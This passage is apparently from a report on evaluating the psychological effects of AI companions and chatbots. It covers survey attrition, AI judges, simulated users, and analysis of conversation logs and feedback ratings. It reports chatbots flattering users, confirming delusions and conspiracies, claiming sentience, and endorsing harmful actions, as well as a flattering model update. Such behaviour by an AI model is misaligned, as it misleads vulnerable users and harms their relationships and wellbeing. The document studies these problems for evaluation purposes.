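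Folk and Dunn urge caution about drawing strong conclusions, but The Star wrote in the headline of *Lonely?* (2026) that talking to a chatbot "will just make you lonelier". An evaluator can avoid some of this overstatement by naming the main measure in advance and reporting the others whatever they show.

The gap between surveys also matters. If a conversation makes someone feel worse for two days, a survey four months later will probably miss it. Short weekly questions can catch such changes, and a broad scale every few months can show whether they build into a lasting change.

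### Changes in what users write

Researchers can also study people who never signed up for a survey. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined Reddit posts by people who mentioned "my Replika" or "my Rep". According to Aalto University's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, it covered nearly 2,000 users, from a year before they first mentioned using the companion to a year after.

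The researchers compared them with people who posted about chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who posted about voice assistants, and people who posted about films or cute animals but not about AI. They matched users on their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress. They then used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change among Replika users. Suppose signs of loneliness rise from 30 to 45 per 1,000 posts among Replika users, and from 30 to 35 among similar people:

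estimated effect = (45 − 30) − (35 − 30) = 10 per 1,000 posts

Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users' posts came to focus more on relationships and express more grief, but also contained more language associated with loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts.

The method assumes that without Replika, both groups would have changed by the same amount. That is doubtful, because the 18 companion users the researchers interviewed often said they had turned to AI during loneliness, grief or a breakup. Matching on past posts can't account for a breakup that happens just before someone downloads the app. The researchers also used each user's first post in a Replika forum as the starting date, which may be months after the person began using the app. And joining a forum gives people a new place to write about being lonely, so their language could change even if their feelings didn't.

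In the interviews, which help explain what the posts can't, people described getting emotional support and rehearsing difficult conversations, then in some cases relying on the companion too much and withdrawing from others. The researchers recruited participants through social media groups for companion users, so the interviews don't show how common these experiences are. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, says that "we don't yet know what these systems are doing to us."

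### People who leave the study

Attrition, the loss of participants during a study, can hide harm. Suppose 1,000 people start using a companion and it harms 100 of them. If 80 of those 100 and 300 of the other 900 stop answering surveys, the final survey will reach 620 people, of whom 20 were harmed. The harm rate will appear to be 3.2% instead of 10%.

| Study | Started | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
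| Kirk and colleagues, four weeks | 1,996 | 1,820 | 91% |
| Guingrich and Graziano, three weeks | 183 | 155 | 85% |
| Folk and Dunn, 12 months | 2,149 | 979 completed all four surveys | 46% |
| Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, about 12 months | 1,182 | 439 | 37% |

Both trials kept most of their participants, partly by paying bonuses for regular participation. Kirk and colleagues also checked that people did not leave some groups more often than others.

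Much of the dropout in the Character.AI study had an ordinary explanation, since about 60% of the original participants were no longer active on Prolific, the website where the researchers had recruited them. But intensive users and people with higher wellbeing were less likely to return. The study therefore lost many heavy users who were doing well, which could make heavy use look more harmful than it is.

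Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used a Heckman correction to account for people who didn't return. They used the first survey and the number of tasks each person had completed on Prolific to estimate that person's chance of returning, then adjusted the main results accordingly. The task count is useful because it strongly predicts who returns but probably has little to do with how a companion affects anyone. The correction can't account for events the researchers didn't know about, such as a crisis six months after the first survey.

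People who stop using the app can still take part in the study. Of the 439 people who returned, 108 no longer used chatbots, and the researchers rightly kept them in the analysis. Someone may quit because the companion upset her or because she no longer needs it, and either reason is worth knowing.

### Averages that hide a harmed minority

Even if no one drops out of a study, a companion app can harm some people without changing the average result. If 90 users become one point less lonely and ten become nine points lonelier, the average change is zero. The trials that found no overall effect on wellbeing don't rule out such harm.

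Some groups may be at higher risk. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions. An evaluator could choose such a group in advance and recruit enough of its members to analyse separately. If the evaluator instead searches dozens of groups afterwards, at least one will almost always seem to have suffered.

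Guingrich and Graziano dealt with part of the problem by scoring answers to their relationship question in two ways. One score ran from harmful to helpful, so opposite answers could cancel out. The other measured only how far each answer was from neutral. If the first score is near zero and the second is high, the app is probably helping some people and harming others.

Counting the people who got clearly worse is also useful. The evaluator decides beforehand how large a drop matters, then compares the share of people with such a drop in each group. The comparison group is essential because some people get worse in any month. If 12% of companion users and 8% of the comparison group get clearly worse, the companion led to about four more such cases per 100 users.

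### Distress after a product change

Companion users can also suffer when a company changes or withdraws the product. In February 2023, Replika's maker blocked erotic role-play with its companions, and many users wrote on Reddit that they were grieving. De Freitas and other researchers found that users felt the original companion was gone and mourned it. Users also protested in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. OpenAI restored the older model for paying users within days, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

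The distress in these cases followed a decision about the product, so an evaluation that looked only for harmful messages would have missed it. But posts by upset users can't show how many people felt this way or for how long. Kirk and colleagues describe the reports of distress after outages and service changes as circumstantial.

The Replika change may also have affected Yuan and colleagues' study of Reddit posts. They identified Replika users from posts made between January 2023 and February 2025, so some of the grief they detected could be a reaction to losing the feature rather than an effect of using a companion.

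In the supplement to *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), Character.AI users averaged 5.0 out of 7 when asked whether they would be sorry if the chatbots were no longer available, but only 3.6 when asked whether they felt out of touch after not using them for a while. Questions about everyday use may therefore understate how much a permanent loss would hurt users.

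At the end of their four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues let participants choose whether to spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. Of those who had used it for a month, 44% did, and they had reported more sadness at parting than the others (66 out of 100, compared with 36). The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high among month-long users as among people who had talked to it only once. This choice is a useful check on what people say in surveys, though it may partly reflect politeness.

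It would be wrong to take a companion away from attached users just to measure their grief. If a change is coming anyway, a company can survey a random sample of users before announcing it, then again after a day, a week, a month and three months. It can also introduce the change to randomly chosen groups on different dates and compare them, although users will hear about it from each other. If everyone gets the change at once, the company can compare people who relied on the feature with similar people who rarely used it.

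People also grieve for things that were good for them, so grief doesn't prove that the relationship was bad for the user. It also doesn't show that the company should have left the product alone. OpenAI had withdrawn a flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and users may have missed some of the same qualities that worried the model's testers. The surveys should include separate questions about how sad people are, whether the loss disrupts their sleep, work or relationships, and whether they now think the companion was good for them.

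### A checklist for a long study

- Before starting, write down the main outcome, the main comparison and how large a change would matter.
- Recruit some people who have never used a companion, because long-term users are the ones who didn't quit.
- Take the first measurements before the first conversation. For existing users, record how long they have used the app.
- Ask one or two short questions every week and use a full scale at the start, middle and end. Don't change the wording. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues changed their question about companionship between surveys, which made the answers harder to compare.
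- Measure time with other people in every survey, so that it is possible to see whether it fell before or after use increased.
- With users' permission, take the amount of use from the app's records instead of their memories.
- Analyse people in the groups to which they were assigned, however much they used the chatbot.
- Keep surveying people who stop using the app, and ask why they stopped.
- Compare those who left the study with those who stayed, separately for each group.
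- Keep a dated record of every change to the model, its memory and its rules. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues had no access to Character.AI's record, so they couldn't tell whether such changes affected their results.
- Report how many people got clearly better or worse in each group, as well as the average.
- Give participants a way to stop a conversation and alert the researchers, as Kirk and colleagues did.
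- Tell participants from the start when they will lose access to the chatbot, and check on them a few weeks afterwards.

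## Using raters and AI judges in place of the user

A study of companion-app users can take months, but a developer may have only days to decide whether to release a model. Evaluators therefore often use a stand-in for the user, such as a paid rater, a clinician, an AI judge or a language model that simulates a user.

One reason to use an AI judge is cost. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, paid annotators $2 to label five to ten social media posts, or at least 20 cents a post. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge to classify 139,808 chatbot replies. One human label for each reply would have cost about $28,000 at 20 cents each.

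Using raters and AI judges in place of users can also protect people. Many users wouldn't want a stranger to read what they tell a chatbot about their marriage, and an AI judge can label the conversation without any employee seeing it. Before a release there are no users to ask, and trying an untested model on someone in a crisis would be reckless.

| Stand-in | What it adds | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
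| Paid rater | Ordinary social experience | The user's history and anything the user didn't write down |
| Clinician or other expert | Training in patterns that users may not recognise | The same, and experts are scarce |
| AI judge | Speed, low cost and some privacy | The same, and its mistakes repeat across thousands of conversations |
| Simulated user | Conversations with a model nobody has used yet | A real life that the conversation could affect |

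### How well outsiders read emotions

Li and colleagues tested whether outsiders can identify the emotions in someone else's writing. They asked 123 social media users in the United States to upload posts from the past year and select the emotions each expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral". This produced 729 posts. Six other people then labelled each post from the same list. Three matched the author in age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also labelled every post. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

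They measured precision, the share of a group's labels that the author had also chosen, and recall, the share of the author's labels that the group found. The F1 score combines the two and is 1 when the labels match perfectly:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

These are averages over all the labels. The last column shows the result after the researchers merged them into seven broad categories such as joy and anger.

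| Who labelled the posts | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1, seven categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People similar to the author | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.47 |
| People different from the author | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Language models | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.54 |

Nobody did well. Merging the categories helped, so some errors were near misses such as confusing joy with excitement, but many were not.

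The models scored higher than both groups of people on F1, and their advantage over people similar to the author came entirely from recall. They tended to select more emotions per post, and they labelled only 0.1% of posts as neutral, compared with 6.3% for the authors. An AI judge that did the same would find distress in conversations that left the user unmoved. These were 2024 models and newer ones may do better, but no model can read a feeling that the author left out. One author wrote "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove." and labelled it with love, excitement and optimism, though little in the words suggests optimism.

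The authors' labels are also imperfect. Li and colleagues thought 9.2% of them clearly didn't fit the post, but kept them because nobody else can check what an author felt. The authors reported which emotions their posts expressed, which is not quite the same as what they felt while writing.

### When raters agree with each other but not with the user

Labat, Demeester and Hoste (2025), in *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz*, made a similar comparison using conversations. In their Wizard of Oz experiment, 179 people each had 12 written conversations with what they thought was a customer-service chatbot, but student workers were secretly writing the replies. The students tried to steer each conversation towards a positive, neutral or negative ending, sometimes by being rude or misunderstanding on purpose.

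Afterwards, participants labelled the emotions in their own messages from the first conversation. Three outside annotators labelled the same conversations, 838 messages in all. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The annotators agreed with each other at 0.61 but with the participants at only 0.21 on average.

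The annotators agreed almost perfectly on gratitude (0.96), probably because grateful people write "thank you". But people also write "thank you" to be polite. Of the messages that either the participant or an annotator labelled as gratitude, 56% got that label only from the annotator. For fear, more than 70% of the labels came only from the participant. A company relying on the annotators would have overestimated how grateful its customers were and missed most of their fear.

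Some of the disagreement was about definitions rather than hidden feelings. Only the annotators had training. In 91% of cases, only the annotators used the label "desire", perhaps because customers don't think of wanting a refund as an emotion. Participants also labelled the first conversation only after finishing all 12, which took about an hour and a half, so they may have forgotten how parts of it felt. An evaluator who repeats the comparison should give users and raters the same definitions and ask users to label each conversation as soon as it ends.

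Raters read the same words, follow the same instructions and know the same conventions, so they can agree with each other and still be wrong about how a reply affected the user. If a reply upset the user and three raters call it harmless, adding a fourth who thinks like them won't reveal the mistake.

AI judges can be even more consistent and still be wrong. Lockwood, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *When Robots Rate Their Own Interactions*, gave five language models transcripts of 25 older adults talking to a robot and asked them to rate, from the robot's point of view, how each person had felt. The models' ratings barely changed when they repeated the task, with a consistency of 0.82 to 0.99 out of 1. Their ratings of enjoyment correlated at 0.46 to 0.72 with what people reported. Their ratings of comfort correlated negatively, at −0.44 to −0.67, with people's own comfort scores, which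 the researchers calculated by reversing answers on whether the conversation "felt strange".

That would mean the models rated people as most comfortable when they felt most strange. A negative result this strong is suspicious, because scoring the question in the wrong direction would also produce it. Lockwood and colleagues argue against a scoring error by pointing to invented conversations in which the models' answers reversed in the same way, but the same error could have affected those too. Their small trial with a live robot provides better evidence. Two of the four participants discussed consciousness with the robot and rated the strangeness 5 out of 5, while the model running the robot rated the strangeness 1. Both participants seemed interested, but people can be interested and uneasy at the same time.

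### The ceiling on correlation

Even a perfect judge would not match users' reports exactly, because the reports contain some noise. A user may misread the question or choose 4 on a day when she could as easily have chosen 5. Reliability can be expressed as the share of the variation in scores that isn't noise. If the noise in two measures is unrelated, it can only weaken the correlation between them:

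observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

The true correlation can't be more than 1, so the observed correlation can't be more than the square root. If an AI judge has a reliability of 0.9 and users' reports have a reliability of 0.7, the ceiling is:

√(0.9 × 0.7) = √0.63 ≈ 0.79

If a judge correlates at 0.5 with users' reports, dividing 0.5 by 0.79 gives an estimated true correlation of about 0.63. This correction helps in deciding whether the judge and the users are responding to the same thing. It doesn't make the judge any better, so someone who plans to use its scores should go by the 0.5.

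The formula also helps check whether noisy self-reports could explain a poor result. Labat and colleagues didn't measure whether participants would give the same labels twice. If we treat the study's agreement figures as correlations, which is only roughly right, then for noise alone to explain the drop from 0.61 to 0.21, the participants' labels would need a reliability of about 0.07 (0.21² ÷ 0.61). Labels that unreliable would be nearly random, so some of the gap must come from real differences between how participants and annotators labelled the messages.

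### Judges tested against other outsiders

Researchers usually validate AI judges against human raters, because raters are easier to find than users, with varying results. In *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025), a study of healthcare chatbots, two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with human annotators' scores. The judges gave nearly everything a high score and missed moderate differences in quality that people noticed. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) found its judge dependable for broad qualities such as tone and empathy, but advised more caution with subtle ethical judgements, on which people also agree less.

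AI judges sometimes agree with human annotators more often than the annotators agree with each other, but this doesn't show that the judges are better at telling what satisfies users. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators read 175 pairs of conversations and guessed which chatbot the user would find more satisfying. Two AI judges agreed with the annotators in 59.0% of ratings on average, while the annotators agreed with each other in 47.4%. Because the annotators were guessing, a judge that matches them may only have learned to make the same guesses. The judges also rarely called a pair a tie, whereas the annotators did so in 22% of ratings.

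Agreement doesn't carry over from one comparison to the next. Suppose a judge correlates at 0.6 with raters, and the raters correlate at 0.6 with users. The lowest possible correlation between the judge and the users is:

0.6 × 0.6 − √((1 − 0.6²) × (1 − 0.6²)) = 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28

The highest is 1.00. Two respectable correlations therefore don't rule out a judge that is useless for predicting what users feel.

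*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) compared language models' questionnaire answers about their own behaviour with ratings of that behaviour by people and AI judges. For one trait, responsiveness, the answers correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's, although the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.59 with each other. The answers and the judges' ratings both came from language models, so both may reflect an idea of responsiveness that the human raters didn't share.

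### Whose judgement raters represent

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reviews research that found people's judgments of safety and offensiveness differ by race, gender and political affiliation. On subjective questions such as politeness, language models agree more closely with White annotators than with Black or Asian ones. A company that replaces a mixed group of raters with an AI judge may therefore narrow the range of opinion without meaning to.

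Two datasets made these differences easier to study. DICES (2023) had dozens of people from different backgrounds rate the safety of each chatbot conversation and kept every rating, so researchers could see who disagreed with whom. PRISM (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and score the replies they got. These first-person scores mostly measure how good a reply was, not whether it did any harm.

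It may help to choose raters who resemble the user, but the benefit seems small. In the study by Li and colleagues, majority votes from people who shared the author's age group, gender and race had a median F1 of 0.29 per post. For people from other backgrounds the median was zero, meaning that on at least half of the posts their vote didn't match any of the author's emotions. Individual annotators differed much less, averaging 0.30 in the similar group and 0.28 in the other. A majority vote discards any emotion that only one of three people noticed, which can turn a small difference between individuals into a large one between groups. Telling the language models the author's age group, gender and race changed their scores only marginally.

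These results are a good reason to keep individual ratings. If one rater in three thinks a reply was manipulative, a majority vote records it as harmless, even though that rater may be the only one who read it as the user did. It is more informative to report that a third of raters objected and to check whether the objections come mainly from one group.

### Simulated users

Developers can run thousands of conversations overnight with simulated users and have an AI judge score them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues may have run the largest such study of psychological harm so far.

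The researchers started with 18 reported cases in which a chatbot seemed to contribute to addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios involving people of different ages, genders and incomes. It also wrote each person's messages in advance, with the crisis usually getting worse from stage to stage. They sent the messages to four chatbot models, producing 157,054 exchanges. They left out 17,246 opening exchanges, and GPT-5-mini labelled the rest by whether the reply made further harm more or less likely. By its labels, 53% of replies improved the user's situation, 37% worsened it and 10% did neither.

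The study can show how the four models responded to the same messages. On average, GPT-5-mini labelled 87% of GPT-5's replies as improvements, compared with 26% for Euryale, a model popular for role-play. GPT-5-mini may be biased towards a model from its own company, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. Some replies were also obviously bad. In one scenario, a girl writes that she shoved her father, who hit a table and "went quiet". Gemma, a model from Google, said it was proud of her for standing up for herself, while GPT-5 asked whether he was conscious and breathing.

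But the labels can't show that anyone's state improved or worsened, because there was no real user. The scripts were also fixed, so the imaginary user got worse and sent the same next message whether the model's advice was perfect or terrible. The study therefore couldn't measure whether bad replies lead to worse conversations.

The judge read a description of the scenario, including the harm to expect, but not the earlier messages, so it couldn't have noticed if a chatbot kept agreeing with someone. Nobody compared its labels with those of clinicians. In one example it labelled the refusal "I can't help with that" as neutral, but it labelled hundreds of similar refusals as making things worse. Differences between the situations may justify this, or the judge may be inconsistent. Since every scenario was a crisis, the 37% isn't an estimate of how often chatbots harm their users.

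Letting the simulated user react to each reply avoids the problem of a fixed script, but the reactions may not be realistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models playing customers in the same 165 tasks, such as booking a flight. The simulated customers were too cooperative and lacked realistic frustration. When the chatbot made a mistake, they tried something else instead of pushing back. They also rated the conversations too generously. GPT-5.1 overestimated overall quality by 18% of the rating scale. On an index of resemblance to real users, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while one group of people measured against another scored 92.7. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic.

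A simulated user's patience is a serious weakness in a test for experienced harm. A real user who feels patronised might argue, go quiet or leave, and each reaction would change the conversation in ways that a patient simulated user never does.

Simulated users also represent some people better than others. Seshadri and colleagues compared a chatbot's success rate on shopping tasks with real and simulated users, at six levels of difficulty. The two rates differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Changing only the model that played the user also moved the chatbot's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%.

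Simulation is still a good way to find bad replies before release, because a reply that is bad for a simulated user would also be bad for a real one. It is much weaker evidence of how many real users would get such a reply, and no evidence of how they would feel.

### What outsiders can notice

A person who has just been flattered for an hour has trouble noticing it, as Cheng and colleagues' experiments showed, but a trained outsider might notice.

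Chi, Ganesan and colleagues studied a behaviour like this in *What Users Cannot See* (2026). They had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post three times, once with no role, once as a close friend and once as a therapist, and two AI judges scored the answers. Both roles made the answers more soothing, but the model more often endorsed the poster's account of events or moral judgement of other people when it answered as a friend, and offered more alternative ways of seeing the situation when it answered as a therapist.

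The researchers showed 90 of the answers to 94 ordinary people, who rated the friend and the therapist about equally helpful (2.87 and 2.78 out of 4). Two annotators with clinical training independently labelled 60 of these answers and both found the same 30 instances of endorsement. A majority of the ordinary raters noticed only 18 of them (60%). With so few instances, the true share could plausibly be between 42% and 75%.

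Despite the title, no user took part. The ordinary raters read replies to someone else's problem, and the person who wrote the post might have noticed more or less than they did. The experts didn't agree very well on endorsement, with a kappa of 0.40. The 30 instances were those both experts found, so they were probably among the clearer ones, but the ordinary raters still missed many.

Endorsing a user's view can also be right, and an expert who reads only the transcript often can't tell whether the facts justify it.

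Experts and users should therefore answer different questions. Trained raters, or AI judges that agree closely with them, can record whether the chatbot flattered, pressured or endorsed. Users can report whether they felt manipulated or uneasy. If an expert finds heavy flattery in a conversation the user reports enjoying, neither is mistaken, and averaging their scores would hide an important difference.

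### Calibrating a judge against users' reports

An evaluator can use an AI judge to estimate users' feelings only after comparing its judgments with what the users themselves report. The procedure below uses unease as an example, and all its numbers are invented.

1. **Collect reports from users.** Ask people to rate their own conversations as soon as they end, as SENSE-7 did for empathy, and to let the evaluator use the transcript. Include people of different ages and dialects and plenty of difficult topics, because a sample with five uneasy users can't test anything. Ask about 100 of them the same question again an hour later to estimate the reliability of the reports.

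2. **Set most of the conversations aside.** Use a small share to write the judge's instructions and keep the rest for the final test. Put all of a person's conversations on the same side, or the judge may seem to generalise when it has only adapted to that person.

3. **Ask the judge to predict the user's answer.** "How comfortable did this user say they felt?" is a better instruction than "Was this conversation harmful?", because it can be right or wrong. Try giving the judge more background. *EmoHarbor* (2026) found that AI judges came closer to human ratings when they also had a profile of the user and a simulation of the user's thoughts at each turn. Check that this works for users' own reports before relying on it.

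4. **Count both kinds of error.** Suppose the final test has 1,000 conversations, each from a different user:

| | User felt uneasy | User did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge predicted unease | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| Judge predicted none | 40 | 820 | 860 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The judge was right in 88% of cases, while a judge that never predicted unease would have been right in 90%. It found 60% of the uneasy users, and 43% of its predictions of unease were correct. Because only 100 users were uneasy, the true share it would find could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 69%.

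5. **Compare the judge with something simpler.** Have a few human raters make the same predictions, and try a basic count of negative words. Lockwood and colleagues found that a simple word-based program tracked people's enjoyment about as well as the language models did. If the AI judge does no better than that, it isn't worth the trouble.

6. **Look at groups separately.** The 60% might consist of 49 out of 70 uneasy users who write standard English (70%) and 11 out of 30 who write in another dialect (37%). A product team that saw only the average would conclude that the second group was having a better time than it was.

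7. **Read the disagreements.** Some will show that the instructions are unclear, and others that the user had a reason for unease that wasn't in the transcript. Don't change a user's answer because the judge's version seems more sensible.

8. **Decide what the judge is good enough for.** With these results, it could pick out conversations for a person to read, or help to compare two similar models. It couldn't tell an individual user that she was upset. An estimate of prevalence would need a correction for the judge's errors, since it predicted unease in 14% of conversations and only 10% of users reported any.

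9. **Repeat the test when anything changes.** A new chatbot may unsettle people in ways the judge has never encountered, and a new version of the judge may score differently. A few hundred fresh reports with each major release will catch large changes. This is especially important if developers use the judge's scores to train the chatbot, because the training may remove only the kinds of unease that the judge can detect.

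## Reading conversation logs and feedback buttons

Evaluators can run an AI judge on users' past conversations. These logs show what people really ask, what the chatbot replies and how a conversation develops over hundreds of messages, but they seldom show how the user felt. The log of the woman who quarrelled with her sister may well end with her thanking the chatbot, because she felt manipulated only the next morning, when she had no reason to reopen the app and say so.

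### A week of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,499,397 randomly chosen conversations from one week of December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for each of these problems. The examples below are invented.

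| Kind of potential | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could lead the user to false beliefs | It tells the woman that her sister is definitely jealous of her |
| Value judgement distortion | The user hands moral judgements to the chatbot | She keeps asking who was in the wrong and accepts each verdict |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve their values | It writes a message breaking off contact, and she sends it unchanged |

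A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four circumstances that might make matters worse: the user treating the AI as an authority, being attached to it, depending on it, and being vulnerable.

Severe potential was rare. Reality distortion was the most common kind, at 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 conversations a day. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability.

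Rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. The chatbot most often distorted reality by agreeing with what the user already believed, and it seldom invented things outright.

To check the judge, a person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The judge matched 74% of the 350 labels exactly and came within one level on 96%. The researchers also ran both models on 5,000 conversations and found that the screening had removed about 12% of those the stronger model rated moderate or severe for any kind of potential.

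Fifty conversations are too few to confirm a rate as low as 0.076%, or about 1,140 conversations. If the judge wrongly gave a severe rating to just 0.5% of the 110,233 conversations that passed the screening, those errors would account for about 550 of the 1,140, or nearly half. Severe cases may also have been missed, which would make the true rate higher. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their results as high-precision estimates. The contrast between relationships and software is easier to trust, because error rates would have to differ greatly between the two topics to produce a gap that large.

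### When users acted on the advice

The researchers also looked for "actualised" distortion, meaning signs that a user had adopted a false belief or done something that didn't fit their values. They found the first in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and the second in 0.018% (about 270). They found no actualised value judgement distortion.

People in the second group sent messages that the chatbot had drafted, often to partners, former partners or relatives, and then regretted it. Their remarks, as summarized by a language model, included "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". The model was told to illustrate rather than quote, so these may not be anyone's exact words.

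Most people in the first group expressed no regret. They still believed in the conspiracies or surveillance that the chatbot had confirmed, even though some had ended relationships or confronted the supposed conspirators. An evaluator who searched logs only for regret would miss them.

Sharma and colleagues think both rates are probably lower bounds. They examined each conversation separately, so they could not count people who came back later to complain in a new chat, and many people who regret a message will never tell the chatbot. But false alarms would raise the rates, so the rates are lower bounds only if the judge missed more cases than it wrongly flagged. The researchers had only a handful of clear examples for checking this part of the method.

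### What a thumbs-up means

The same study examined more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a thumbs-up more often than rated conversations overall. The pattern was consistent across topics, so it isn't only because people rate personal conversations more kindly than technical ones.

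| Conversations | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential, all three kinds | Above the baseline |
| User had adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
| User had acted against their values | Well below the baseline |
| User had adopted a value judgement that wasn't their own | Well below the baseline |

These results suggest that people rate a chatbot lower only for harm they have noticed. That fits the laboratory experiments in which people rated flattering or manipulative models about as highly as others, or higher. But the low ratings in the third row are partly a result of the method. The judge often identified a mistaken action from the regret the user expressed, and someone who has just written "you made me do stupid things" is unlikely to press thumbs-up. The last row is even weaker evidence, because the researchers had found no clear examples for checking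 that part of the judge.

The ratings also applied to whole conversations, so a user may have approved of a conversation because of one useful fact, despite the flattery around it. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer.

A user may press thumbs-up because the answer was correct or funny, because they felt relieved, or because the chatbot took their side. The rating records their immediate reaction, so it misses any later regret. A thumbs-down is just as ambiguous, because a user may press it after a factual error, a refusal or an insult.

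Most importantly, users choose whether to rate a conversation, so the share of negative ratings can change even when the rate of unease does not. Suppose 500 of 10,000 conversations (5%) leave the user uneasy, and 2% of the other 9,500 get a thumbs-up, which makes 190. If 4% of the uneasy conversations get a thumbs-down, those 20 make up 9.5% of all ratings. If most uneasy users close the app instead and only 0.4% of their conversations get a thumbs-down, those two make up about 1%.

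Changes over time are equally hard to interpret. In the ratings data, the share of conversations with moderate or severe potential rose during 2025, with a sharp increase around June. New Claude models came out at about that time, but Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any one cause. The share may have risen because better models gave people fewer coding errors to complain about. If 50 of 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 300 complaints about errors then disappear, the worrying share rises from 5% to 7.1%, even though there are still only 50 worrying conversations.

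Companies can also use ratings to train their models, as OpenAI did before its flattering GPT-4o update. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which helps train chatbots by predicting which answers people will prefer. They used 360 invented prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and had the preference model choose among them. The chosen answers were about as disempowering as the average answer, so the model neither strongly favored such answers nor discouraged them.

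Evaluators can learn more from feedback buttons by asking a random sample of the people who press one why they did, with choices such as "It was wrong" and "Something about it felt off". They should also ask some people who didn't press a button.

### Complaints in the conversation itself

Many users who ignore the buttons tell the chatbot directly that something is wrong. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 1,000 such complaints from real conversations and had two models try to improve the original answers, with and without seeing the complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the complaint and 70% without it. The smaller model fixed it in 53% with the complaint and 26% without it.

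The researchers then showed an AI judge pairs of answers in which only the one informed by the user's complaint had fixed the problem. The judge preferred that answer in just 34% of the larger model's pairs and 54% of the smaller model's. These figures are rough because a second AI judge decided which answers were fixed, and it agreed poorly with a human check on real complaints (a kappa of 0.24). Agreement was much better on errors the researchers had planted (0.81), but the first judge still chose correctly in only 55% and 81% of pairs. An evaluator who relies on an AI judge alone may therefore miss faults that users have explicitly pointed out.

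The complaints that Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out may be the most interesting for studying experienced harm. They kept only complaints that would apply to anyone asking the same question, about 48% of the total, and discarded those about personal preference. They might well have discarded a complaint like "You sound cold." Complaints can also have causes other than a bad answer, and *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) discusses two of them, badly written prompts and refusals.

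### Logs from people who reported harm

A random sample of ordinary conversations contains few of the worst cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) sought out such cases for *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*. They used public announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth to invite people who felt that a chatbot had harmed them to upload their conversations. They got other logs from the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people harmed by AI, and journalists referred some participants. They excluded logs that were not in English, were hard to process or showed no signs of delusion.

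The remaining logs covered 19 people and contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One of the 19 had died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Unlike surveys, logs can include people who have died.

The team read the logs, drafted 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, and reduced them to 28. The codes cover flattery, romantic or friendly attachment, suicide and violence, delusional content, and the user's mental health. An AI judge scored how well each message fitted each code, using the three previous messages as context.

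By the judge's count, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas in 37.5%. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. This could be because romance keeps people talking, or because people who talk for hours are more likely to fall in love.

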